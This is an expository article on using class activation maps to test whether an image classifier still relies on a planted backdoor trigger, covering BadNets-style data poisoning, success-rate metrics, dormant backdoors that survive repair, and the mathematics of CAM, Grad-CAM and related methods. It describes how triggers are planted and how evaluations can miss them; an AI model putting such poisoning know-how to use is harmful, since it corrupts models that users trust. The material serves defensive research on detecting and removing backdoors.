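# Class activation maps as a check on whether an image classifier still relies on a trigger

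## Triggers, classifiers and the question put to a heatmap

A class activation map is a heatmap, laid over an image, that shows where a classifier's internal features support a chosen class. Security researchers use these maps to check whether an image classifier relies on a pattern that somebody planted during its training, and whether any of that reliance remains after an attempt to remove it.

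A *learned signature* is any pattern that a classifier has learned to treat as evidence for a class. Most signatures are ones the designers wanted, such as wings for "airplane". A *trigger* is a signature that an attacker plants during training so that the model assigns images containing it to a class the attacker chose, the *target class*. A *backdoored model* behaves normally on clean images but predicts the target class when the trigger is present. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, were among the first to build one. They were concerned that, because training is expensive, many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished model, and either route lets a stranger choose the weights. They stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and their backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

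### A white square in the corner

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and computes one number for each class, called the *class score* or logit. A last step turns the scores into probabilities, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. In a convolutional classifier, most of the computation between pixels and scores happens in layers of small filters. Each filter slides across its input and produces a grid of numbers called a *feature map*, with large values where the filter's pattern occurs and small values elsewhere. Early filters tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones combine these into more complex shapes. The feature maps get coarser in later layers, and the final layers convert the last set into class scores.

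*Illuminating the Black Box* (Hoang, 2025) provides a simple running example. It uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes. Hoang put a white square, 4 pixels by 4, in the bottom-right corner of 1,500 of the 50,000 training photographs and labelled those photographs "airplane". Their subjects vary but they all contain the square, so during ordinary training a filter that responds to a white corner and raises the "airplane" score reduces the error. The trained network still recognises a frog in an unaltered photograph, but classifies the same photograph as an airplane if a white square is added to the corner.

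Hoang's network ends in 256 feature maps. Two pooling steps each halve the grid, so, assuming the convolutions keep its size, each map is 8 cells by 8, and each cell corresponds to a block of 4 by 4 pixels. The white square exactly fills the bottom-right block, so the question for a heatmap is whether the corner cell is hot. However, a cell's position is only a rough guide to which pixels affect its value, because the filters overlap. Adding up their sizes shows that a single cell in the last layer can depend on a patch 24 pixels wide, three quarters of the photograph's width.

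The case is typical of the research and about the easiest available. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tried on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, an older set of handwritten digits, mostly with simple visible patches. Other attackers vary the trigger from one image to the next or spread a faint pattern over the whole image. When the pattern covers the whole image, knowing where the heat lies helps little.

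### What the success rate leaves open

Two figures describe a backdoored model. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the target class. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, compute the success rate on images from every class except the target, and *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) does the same. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so if the target class, airplanes, were included, a model that ignored the square and labelled every image correctly would still have an attack success rate of 10%.

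The success rate and clean accuracy can both be very high at once, so a buyer who checks a model only on clean images will not find the backdoor. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) reports a success rate of 99.97% and a clean accuracy of 93.73% for an attack with a 3-by-3 checkerboard in the corner and "plane" as the target. In the handwritten-digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, planting a backdoor aimed at a single target digit raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points.

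If the owner finds the trigger, they can try an *intervention*, which is any change meant to end the model's reliance on a pattern. Fine-tuning continues the training on trusted images. Pruning removes the channels or neurons that seem to respond to the pattern. Unlearning tries to undo the influence of particular training examples, for instance by training the model away from the planted answer. The usual test is whether the attack success rate has dropped and clean accuracy has held.

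The success rate should fall to that of a *control model*, a comparable model whose training never included the trigger. That rate is usually above zero, since any imperfect classifier will call some frogs airplanes with or without a square. If a clean model is right 82% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes, it will label about 2% of the non-airplanes "airplane". The same comparison is central to research on unlearning. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal of exact unlearning as a model indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Training a control takes a lot of compute, and the owner of a downloaded model may have no means of making one, but without it the owner can't tell what result to expect on a given measure from a model that doesn't rely on the trigger.

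Even with a control, a low success rate applies only to the trigger that the tester used. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) describes an experiment in which the success rate was sensitive to where a small square was placed in the test images, even though the square looked the same. The success rate was also sensitive to changes in appearance. A tester who guesses the trigger slightly wrong can therefore measure a low success rate on an unrepaired model.

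The success rate also counts only flips to the target class. If the model stops labelling the frog with the square an airplane and labels it a truck instead, the rate falls even though the square still decides the answer. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), which uses a text classifier as its example, warns that the rate can miss trigger effects that have shifted to other labels. It instead compares accuracy on triggered inputs with that of a retrained clean model. In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a similar measure called robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. Success rate and robust accuracy can add up to at most 100%, and any shortfall is the share of triggered images assigned to a class that is neither the target nor the true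 one.

Overall clean accuracy can hide damage to individual classes. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, describe a repair on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, that cut the attack success rate to 0.05% and raised overall clean accuracy by 0.72 points. The worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points, depending on the run.

More careful counting can close all of these gaps, but a model can, at least sometimes, pass every such count and still carry the backdoor in a dormant form. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, found that repaired models with very low success rates can retain features of the trigger that clean models lack. Hoang brings in heatmaps for this reason, since a practitioner who sees only the success rate cannot tell whether the backdoor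 is gone or "merely hidden" deeper in the network. A heatmap is an obvious candidate for a second kind of evidence because it draws on the feature maps behind the outputs that a success rate records.

### Signatures that nobody planted

A map is also useful because measuring a success rate requires a trigger to stamp on the test images, and with an accidental signature nobody knows what to stamp.

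Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied chest radiographs from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common in the images from Mount Sinai (34.2%) than in those from the National Institutes of Health (1.2%), so a rule that ranked patients from these two systems by hospital alone would place a random pneumonia case above a random non-case about 86% of the time. A convolutional network could identify the hospital almost perfectly. When the researchers drew class activation maps for a network trained to do this, the maps highlighted, among other areas, a metal token at the edge of the picture. Technicians use these tokens to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens differed from site to site.

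Although no attacker was involved, the token is much like the white square. Both are small objects near the corner of the image that are irrelevant to the task, but from which a network can infer a useful answer. A tester who already knows where the square is uses the map to check for heat there, whereas people noticed the token only because of the map.

### Support, effect and association

Writers on this subject often say that a model "attends to" the trigger, and Hoang describes the model's attention shifting from the square to the object. With class activation maps, "attends to" means that the map highlights the region. It does not refer to the attention weights in a transformer, which set how much each part of the input draws on every other part. Hoang's network is a different type and has no such weights.

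The looseness would do no harm if "the model attends to the square" had one meaning. Say that someone stamps the square on the frog, draws the map for "airplane", and finds the bottom-right corner glowing. People take that picture to establish any of the following:

- **Support.** Features at this location support the class. For this image, the numbers that the feature maps hold at the corner push the "airplane" score up.
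- **Effect.** Changing these pixels would change the output. Without the square the "airplane" score would fall, perhaps far enough for "frog" to win.
- **Association.** The model still holds a link between the trigger and the class. This is a claim about the weights, so it covers images that nobody has tried yet.

A map gives direct evidence only about support. The computation weights the feature maps from one image by how they bear on one class score, without rerunning the model on an altered image or examining how its weights would handle a different one. Even for support, the map has to be *faithful*, meaning that it highlights only what the model used for the score, and not every class activation method guarantees that.

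The radiographs show how a region can strongly support a network's answer yet have little effect on it. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions, one for each cell of the last feature maps, and calculated what the network would conclude from each cell alone. In a sample of 100 radiographs from the National Institutes of Health, an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The token was among the hottest spots, but the network, in their words, "did not require this indicator". Covering the token would probably not change the answer, because so much else in the image identifies the hospital. However, a cell's value in a deep network can depend on distant pixels, so some of those roughly 36 regions may have been responding to the token, and only covering it would show whether the answer changes.

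*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports an experiment of that sort on models trained to detect COVID-19. The researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative radiograph. Adding a marker more common among the positive images raised the predicted odds of disease, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less influence, which is an important comparison because pasting anything into a radiograph may change the output a little. The researchers edited the images and reran the models, so the results are evidence that the markers affected the predictions.

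The white square is easier to replace in a test, because the tester has the original frog photograph and can restore the corner that the square covered. An old radiograph has no original without the token, so the tester has to choose what to put in its place, and the test result may depend on that choice.

Association is the claim that matters to a security team, and it is the one a map is furthest from showing. In one of their traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was in the image. They then adapted the American network to Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might, by keeping the convolutional layers and retraining the later ones from scratch on clean pictures. The same neurons still fired on the trigger. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, whereas the trigger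 made a difference of only 2.5 points for a network adapted from a clean one. The case is an imperfect match for the white square, since this trigger never had a single target class. Still, retraining had replaced every layer after those neurons without removing the response to the trigger, and a user with only clean Swedish photographs would have had no triggered image to make a map that revealed it.

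Published descriptions of the method tend to mix these claims. Wu and colleagues list Grad-CAM, the best-known member of the family, among the tools that can show whether the trigger activates the backdoor, which sounds like a claim about effect. Hoang goes further, writing that practitioners can visually verify that a backdoor has been removed by watching the heatmap change during unlearning. But a corner that has gone cold shows only that, on the images tested, features at that location no longer add to the "airplane" score. Concluding that the backdoor is gone also requires evidence about effect and about association, which the map does not provide.

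## How a class activation map is computed

Class activation maps were first used to locate objects in photographs. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) studied networks trained on labels for whole images, such as "dog", with no information about where the dog was. They found that in one common kind of network, a weighted sum of the feature maps recovers the object's location. This sum also gives the word "support" an exact meaning, and most later methods change only how the weights are chosen.

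### From feature maps to a class score

Say that the last convolutional layer produces $K$ feature maps, each a grid of $Z$ cells, and write $A^k_{ij}$ for the number in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$. The network first applies *global average pooling*, which replaces each feature map by its mean:

$$F^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

A single linear layer then turns these means into class scores. For class $c$ it multiplies each mean by a weight $w^c_k$, adds up the results, and adds a constant $b_c$, the bias:

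$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k F^k + b_c$$

Training sets the weights. A large positive weight means the pattern represented by feature map $k$ counts strongly towards the class, and a negative weight means it counts against the class. Location has no effect at this stage, because shuffling the cells of a feature map does not change its mean.

To get the location back, substitute the first formula into the second and change the order of addition, so that the sum over channels comes first and the sum over cells comes afterwards:

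$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big) + b_c$$

The bracket holds one number for each cell. Those numbers are the original class activation map, usually abbreviated to CAM:

$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The class score is therefore exactly the mean of the map plus the bias. Each cell adds its value divided by $Z$ to the score. For this kind of network, saying that features at a location support a class means that their cell adds to that class's score.

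Zhou and colleagues leave out the division by $Z$, so their map adds up to the score instead of averaging to it. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the mean. The two maps differ only by a constant factor. Zhou and colleagues also set the bias to zero, which they say has little or no effect on accuracy.

Karjauv (2026) interprets the same identity another way in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*. Applying the linear layer, including its bias, to the $K$ numbers at a single cell, as though that cell were the whole image, gives a class score for the cell. The image's score is the mean of all the cells' scores. Zech and colleagues did the same kind of calculation for the regions of their radiographs.

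Because the score is an average over the map, each cell on an 8 by 8 grid adds only 1/64 of its value to the score. If a white square acts through one cell, that cell has to reach 64 on the map to raise the "airplane" score by 1. A small trigger that flips the prediction of such a network therefore has to produce either one very hot cell or a group of moderately hot ones.

### An example with two channels

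Real networks have hundreds of channels, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that the last feature maps are only 2 cells by 2, and that the image is a frog with the white square in its bottom-right corner. One channel responds to the square and the other to the animal, which sits towards the upper left:

$$A^{\text{trigger}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A^{\text{object}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

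For "airplane", the target class, let the trigger channel have weight 1.0 and the object channel weight 0.2, with no bias. (The object channel might respond to any compact shape against a plain background, which would be weak evidence for an airplane.) Both feature maps have a mean of 2, so the "airplane" score is 1.0 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.4. The map is

$$M_{\text{airplane}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

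Its four values add up to 9.6 and average 2.4, which matches the score. The corner cell holds 8 of the 9.6, or 83% of the heat.

The same two feature maps give a different picture for a different class. Let "frog" have weight −0.5 for the trigger channel and 1.0 for the object channel. Its map is

$$M_{\text{frog}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

which averages 1.0, so "airplane" wins by 2.4 to 1.0. If the trigger channel fell to zero, "frog" would win by 2.0 to 0.4. The square thus changes the answer in two ways at once, by adding 2.0 to one score and taking 1.0 from the other, and a map drawn for "airplane" can only show the first.

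### Gradients in place of weights

CAM needs a single weight that connects each feature map to each class, and many networks have no such weight. VGG-16, an older network still used in many experiments, passes its feature maps through three dense layers, in which every output depends on every input. To draw maps for networks like that, Zhou and colleagues replaced the dense layers with pooling and one linear layer, then retrained the result on 1.3 million images. In most cases this lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. Retraining is a bigger problem for somebody checking a suspect model, because they would then be looking at a different model, in which the backdoor may have changed.

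Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced, works on the network without modifying it. It uses the gradient of a class score with respect to each cell, which is the rate at which the score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. Training software routinely computes gradients, so they are easy to obtain. The procedure for one image and one class is as follows.

1. Run the image through the network and take the class score.
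2. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to every cell of every feature map in the chosen layer, normally the last convolutional one.
3. For each channel, average the gradients over all its cells. The average is the channel's weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results, cell by cell.
5. Replace negative values with zero, an operation known as ReLU.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

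In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

Step 3 averages the gradients over locations within each channel. *Benchmarking Class Activation Map Methods for Explainable Brain Hemorrhage Classification* (2025) incorrectly says that Grad-CAM averages gradients "across channels", which would leave no separate weight for each feature map.

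Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they wanted only the features that count in favour of the class, and they expected negative cells to belong to other objects in the picture. When they left it out, the error in locating objects on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. The ReLU is therefore worth keeping for locating objects, but in a trigger check it discards useful information. In the "frog" map above, the −4 in the corner becomes 0, so the cell that most lowered the score for the correct class looks the same as a cell that had no effect. The map's average also no longer matches the "frog" score, since the trimmed map averages 2.0 and the score is 1.0. Anyone who can run Grad-CAM can keep this information by saving the grid before step 5.

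Step 6 usually uses bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between cells with gradual transitions. For VGG-16, this turns a 14 by 14 grid of numbers into a smooth picture 224 pixels wide. The interpolation creates the soft edges of the blobs but adds no information. Most software also rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 before colouring them, so a weak map and a strong one can look equally bright.

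Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed a method that skips the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies the number in each cell by that cell's own gradient and then adds over the channels:

$$L^c_{\text{HiResCAM}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication location by location. ReLU and enlargement follow as before if the map is for display.

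### When the three methods give the same map

For a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree up to scale at the last convolutional layer. The proof is short. If the number in one cell of feature map $k$ rises by a small amount, the mean $F^k$ rises by $1/Z$ of that amount, and the class score changes by $w^c_k$ times as much again. Hence

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

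The right-hand side contains no $i$ or $j$, so every cell in a channel has the same gradient. Grad-CAM takes the average of $Z$ equal numbers, which is that number. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by the same number directly. Before ReLU, both methods produce

$$\sum_k \frac{w^c_k}{Z} A^k = \frac{1}{Z} M_c$$

which is CAM divided by the number of cells. In the two-channel example the gradients are 0.25 throughout the trigger channel and 0.05 throughout the object channel. Both methods give 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 2, a quarter of the CAM values, and the corner cell still holds 83% of the heat.

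Many networks used in practice end this way. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among them. To compare HiResCAM with Grad-CAM, they had to build variants of ResNet and DenseNet without the pooling step.

Now let more dense layers follow the pooling. The class score is then some function $g$ of the pooled means, possibly a complicated one, $S_c = g(F^1, \dots, F^K)$. The chain rule gives

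$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial F^k}$$

and again nothing on the right depends on the location. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM still coincide, because the later layers receive only the mean of each feature map and every cell has an equal share in that mean.

CAM no longer applies, because no single weight connects a feature map to a class. The exact link with the score is generally lost too, because $\partial g/\partial F^k$ is a slope at one particular image, and a slope multiplied by a value need not equal what that value contributed. Karjauv similarly notes that cell scores are no longer an exact breakdown of the image's score once the final layers are nonlinear. Draelos and Carin's proofs do not cover networks that end in several dense layers. So if Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same picture for such a network, the match results from the pooling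 and is not evidence that the picture is faithful.

Agreement fails when the network has no pooling and flattens the feature maps instead. Flattening lays all $K \times Z$ numbers out in one long list, and the next layer gives each entry its own weight. With a single linear layer after the flattening, the score is

$$S_c = \sum_k\sum_{i,j} w^c_{k,ij}\,A^k_{ij} + b_c$$

and the gradient at each cell is $w^c_{k,ij}$, which can differ from one location to the next. HiResCAM multiplies each number by the weight that the network itself applied to it, so the map adds up to the score, bias aside. That is the basis of the guarantee that Draelos and Carin prove: for any convolutional network ending in one fully connected layer, HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer highlights the locations that increased the class score and no others. Grad-CAM replaces all the weights in a channel with their average.

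A small change to the example shows the size of the effect. The feature maps stay the same, but the model now flattens them. The trigger channel has weight 1 in the bottom-right cell and 0 in the other three, and the object channel has weight 0.2 everywhere. HiResCAM still gives 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 8. For the same model, image and class, Grad-CAM averages the trigger channel's weights to 0.25, which lowers the corner cell to 2 and its share of the heat from 83% to 56%. In other cases, the averaging puts heat on cells that the final layer doesn't use at all.

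MobileNetV2 in its standard form ends in global average pooling, so the proof implies that the two kinds of map would match for a final feature map of any size. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), which converts malicious programs into images and classifies them, reports a "striking" similarity between the maps on MobileNetV2 but attributes it to the small size of the final feature map, 7 cells by 7.

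The proofs also apply only to the layer just before the pooling. An earlier layer is followed by more convolutions, so the gradients generally vary from cell to cell, and the methods can differ even in a ResNet. The last layer is the usual choice anyway, as *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) notes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located objects progressively worse at shallower layers, whose filters respond to local detail. But their objects were things like cats, and a shallower layer might represent a white square quite well because the square is local detail.

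### Other ways of choosing the weights

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *FD-CAM*, write most of the family as one formula, a weighted sum of feature maps followed by an optional ReLU:

$$L^c = \Phi\Big(\sum_k \omega^c_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is either ReLU or the identity function, and the methods differ in how they set $\omega^c_k$. HiResCAM and LayerCAM do not fit this formula because their weights vary by location within a channel. LayerCAM, unlike HiResCAM, keeps only the positive gradients.

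Grad-CAM++ is similar to Grad-CAM, but it discards negative gradients and takes a weighted average of the rest, with weights based on higher-order derivatives of the score. It was designed to work better on images that contain several objects of the same class.

Score-CAM uses no gradients. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it, which darkens the image wherever the feature map is low. It then runs the model on the darkened image and records the difference between the class score and the score for a baseline image. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, describe the last step, which converts these differences into positive weights that add up to 1. Because the weights are all positive, even a feature map that counts against the class adds some heat to the final map.

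Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero and uses the fall in the class score, as a fraction of the original score, as that feature map's weight. In a network with pooling, one linear layer and no bias, zeroing feature map $k$ removes $w^c_k F^k$ from the score, so the weight is the share of the score that the channel contributed. In the two-channel example the shares are 2.0/2.4 and 0.4/2.4, a ratio of five to one, and the class activation map matches CAM up to scale only because both channels have the same mean. When the means differ, high values in a channel increase its contribution to the class activation map twice, once through the weight and once through the feature map itself.

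Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM both need an extra run of the model for every channel, which would mean 256 runs per image for Hoang's last layer. Li and colleagues point out two further weaknesses. First, several channels often carry nearly the same feature, so removing one may barely change the score while the others still respond. If ten channels respond to the white square, each may look unimportant when removed alone. Second, they argue that when a class scores very low, the changes in its score may be too small to single out the right channels. In one of their photographs, for example, the model gives "dog" a probability of 97.12% and "cat" only 0.68%. The target class often has a low score after a successful intervention, which is when a tester wants to draw its map.

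Eigen-CAM is the only one of the four methods that does not use the class score, so its maps for "frog" and "airplane" are identical. It computes the first principal component of the feature maps, which is the combination of channels that captures the most variation in them, and draws that. In the example, the trigger channel contains by far the largest value, and Eigen-CAM would highlight the corner whether the final layer gave that channel a weight of 1.0 or zero. A highlighted corner on an Eigen-CAM map shows that the network's features respond strongly to the square, but not whether that response counts towards "airplane".

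### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a *token*. Layers of attention then mix information between the tokens. Many versions add a *class token*, which corresponds to no patch, and compute the class scores from that token alone. ViT-B/16, a standard model, divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches and represents each patch with 768 numbers.

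Vision transformers have no convolutional feature maps, so Grad-CAM needs a substitute. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*. It takes the tokens from a chosen layer, leaves out the class token, and treats each of the 768 positions in a token as a channel with 196 cells, one for each patch. It averages the gradients over the patches to get a weight for each channel, adds up the weighted channels, and applies ReLU. It then arranges the resulting 196 numbers in a 14 by 14 grid. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays* (2025) gives the same formula for radiographs.

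The choice of layer matters much more in a transformer than in a convolutional network. The radiograph work takes its tokens from the end of the last block, after the final round of attention. If the scores come from the class token alone, changing a patch token at that point cannot change the prediction, so its gradient is zero and so is every average of such gradients. Wall and colleagues show maps from the final layer that are almost blank for this reason. Someone running a trigger check could mistake a blank map for a successful repair.

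One way around the problem is to take the tokens before an attention step, as the software library pytorch-grad-cam does. Another is to use the gradients at the class token as the channel weights. But each option gives a different map, and Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible versions of Grad-CAM for ViT-B/16 alone. They applied many of them to one photograph of a terrier that the model had classified correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted the surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the expected map.

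They also read 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods designed for convolutional networks, and just 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work on one. To identify the map, a report needs to give the layer, the point within the layer, and the tokens whose gradients set the weights, not just "Grad-CAM on a vision transformer". A comparison of a model before and after an intervention has to keep all of these fixed.

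Some transformers have no class token and average their patch tokens instead. Karjauv observes that the original derivation applies unchanged to these models, with final patch tokens in place of cells. Plain CAM therefore works on them, and the map's mean equals the class score, excluding the bias.

### A cell is not a patch of the image

The formulas so far assign heat to cells of a grid, and the enlarged heatmap lays that grid over the photograph. The area of the photograph that affects a cell's value, its *receptive field*, is much larger than the block beneath the cell. The width of the receptive field and the step, which is the distance in the image between neighbouring cells, both start at 1 pixel. Each layer with a filter or pooling window $n$ cells wide adds $(n-1)$ times the current step to the width, and each pooling layer that halves the grid then doubles the step. In a small network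 with two 3-by-3 convolutions, a 2-by-2 pooling layer, two more convolutions, another pooling layer and a last convolution, the width grows from 1 to 3, 5, 6, 10, 14, 16 and finally 24 pixels, the same as in Hoang's network, while the step grows only to 4.

On a 32-pixel photograph, this makes the location imprecise. The receptive field of the bottom-right cell covers the bottom-right 14 by 14 pixels and extends beyond the picture, so heat in that cell could come from part of the frog. The white square falls within the receptive fields of 16 of the 64 cells, so some of its effect may show up well away from the corner. The maps still give some information about location because pixels near the middle of a receptive field usually have the most influence.

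Receptive fields are even larger in larger networks. By the same calculation, a cell in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 depends on a patch 196 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide.

An experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues shows that even a correct map can leave blank parts of the image that affect the prediction. They trained a version of VGG-16 in which the first dense layer had no connection to the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in the last feature maps. Those rows make up 64% of the grid, but only the bottom 24% of the image was cut off from the prediction, because pixels above that could still affect the class score through the receptive fields of the five connected rows. The enlarged HiResCAM map was blank over the bottom 61% of the image, so more than a third of the image could affect the prediction while showing no heat. The map correctly marked the cells the dense layers used,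 but those cells depended on pixels much further down.

Attention removes even this limit, because any token can draw on any other. Karjauv measured the result on ImageNet photographs by computing a class score for each cell and checking the cells outside the box around the object. In two transformer-based models, at least one of these background cells predicted the object's class in 89% and 90% of images. When Karjauv covered the object and ran the models again, the figures fell to 36% and 38%, so most of the apparent background evidence had come from the object. For three convolutional networks, the figures started between 35% and 55% and fell to between 25% and 35%. Covering part of a photograph also makes it unusual, and Karjauv advises caution about the exact numbers. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that in a transformer, a white square in one corner could produce heat almost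 anywhere on the map.

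## Setting up a trigger check and scoring it

A tester who knows the trigger still has to choose the images, class, layer and mapping method, then decide how to score the resulting map. Any of these choices can change the result as much as a successful intervention would.

### Images and class

It is best to use pairs of images, the same photograph with and without the trigger. The two versions differ only in the trigger, so any difference between their maps must come from it. Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, made such pairs from chest radiographs, using a black square of at most 4 by 4 pixels as the trigger. In their example, the heat lay over the middle of the lungs on the clean radiograph and moved towards the breastbone, where the trigger was, on the triggered version. Someone who saw only the second map might have thought the classifier was responding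 to anatomy.

The photographs should come from classes other than the target, as they do for the success rate, because a real airplane produces heat on the "airplane" map even without the trigger. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, drew maps only for triggered images that the model misclassified. That works for a model with a working backdoor, but it is a problem for a before-and-after comparison because few images are still misclassified after an intervention, so the "after" maps would come from a small, unusual set. It is safer to choose the images before the intervention and use the same ones for every model.

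The map should always explain the target class. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) likewise advise confirming that a model relies on a visible signal by using inputs that contain the signal and explaining the class it goes with. They tested other kinds of heatmap, but the same reasoning applies to class activation maps.

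Many Grad-CAM tools explain the predicted class by default, which can make a partial repair look complete. In the two-channel example, suppose an intervention cuts the trigger channel's weight for "airplane" from 1.0 to 0.1 and changes nothing else. On the triggered frog, the "airplane" score drops from 2.4 to 0.6, so the classifier now predicts "frog", which scores 1.0. A tool that follows the prediction would draw the "airplane" map before the intervention, with 83% of the heat in the corner, and the "frog" map afterwards, with none there. But the intervention didn't change the "frog" map, and the "airplane" map still has 0.8 in the corner, a third of its heat.

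The true class needs a map too, because the predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If the intervention instead subtracts 0.9 from the trigger channel's weight for both classes, the weight for "airplane" falls to 0.1 as before, and the weight for "frog" falls from −0.5 to −1.4. The scores become 0.6 and −0.8, which are still 1.4 apart, so the probabilities don't change and the backdoor is intact. Yet the "airplane" map is identical to the one from the partial repair. Only the "frog" map differs, with −4 in the corner after the partial repair and −11.2 here. An intervention is unlikely to do exactly this, but fine-tuning can shift the weights in this direction without increasing training error.

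Subtracting the true class's map from the target's, cell by cell before applying ReLU, is a simple way to combine the two into a map of the difference between their scores. Its corner cell holds 12 in the original model, 4.8 after the partial repair and 12 in the model whose backdoor is intact. Grad-CAM can produce this map directly because it works with any differentiable output, as Selvaraju and colleagues point out.

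### Score or probability

Both Selvaraju and colleagues and Draelos and Carin compute gradients of the class score, before the softmax step that turns scores into probabilities. Lin and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as using the gradient of a probability, and the two versions can behave very differently. With two classes, $c$ and $d$, the gradient of the probability $p_c$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = p_c\,(1-p_c)\,\frac{\partial (S_c - S_d)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

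The factor in front is 0.09 when the model gives the class a probability of 90%, and about 0.001 when the probability is 99.9%. A backdoored model often gives the target class a probability close to 100% when the trigger is present, so its raw map would be extremely faint. An intervention that only lowered the probability from 99.9% to 90% could make the map about ninety times stronger. A map computed from the class score doesn't include this factor.

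The last layer of Hoang's network includes softmax, so the network outputs probabilities. Anyone who draws maps for a network like this has to take the gradient of the class score before softmax, and a report should say whether they did.

### Layer and method

The last convolutional layer is the default because the guarantees proved for HiResCAM apply there, but for a tiny trigger, an earlier layer is worth adding. Nwadike and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps at the last convolutional layer of a DenseNet-121 and at a middle layer, the 207th of 287. The middle layer located the trigger more finely. They chose it because its feature maps were the same size as the last layer's, so extra cells can't explain the improvement. They suggest that earlier layers better represent low-level features such as a few black pixels. A smaller receptive field may also have helped. The evidence is thin, though,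 because they show only one radiograph, and the middle layer also produced some stray heat on the clean version.

Class activation maps from different layers are separate measurements. If an evaluator looks at several layers after an intervention and reports only the map with the least activation on the trigger, the check is biased toward finding that the classifier no longer relies on it. The evaluator should therefore choose the layer before looking at the maps.

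HiResCAM is a better choice than Grad-CAM wherever the two differ, as they can in networks that flatten their feature maps. One reason is that Grad-CAM tends to spread heat, and heat that spreads beyond a small trigger makes the model look less reliant on it. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps from a ResNet-34 with its pooling removed. For dogs, the workers judged the Grad-CAM highlight bigger in 71% of their answers and the HiResCAM highlight bigger in 14%. They also judged Grad-CAM's highlight bigger more often for most other classes.

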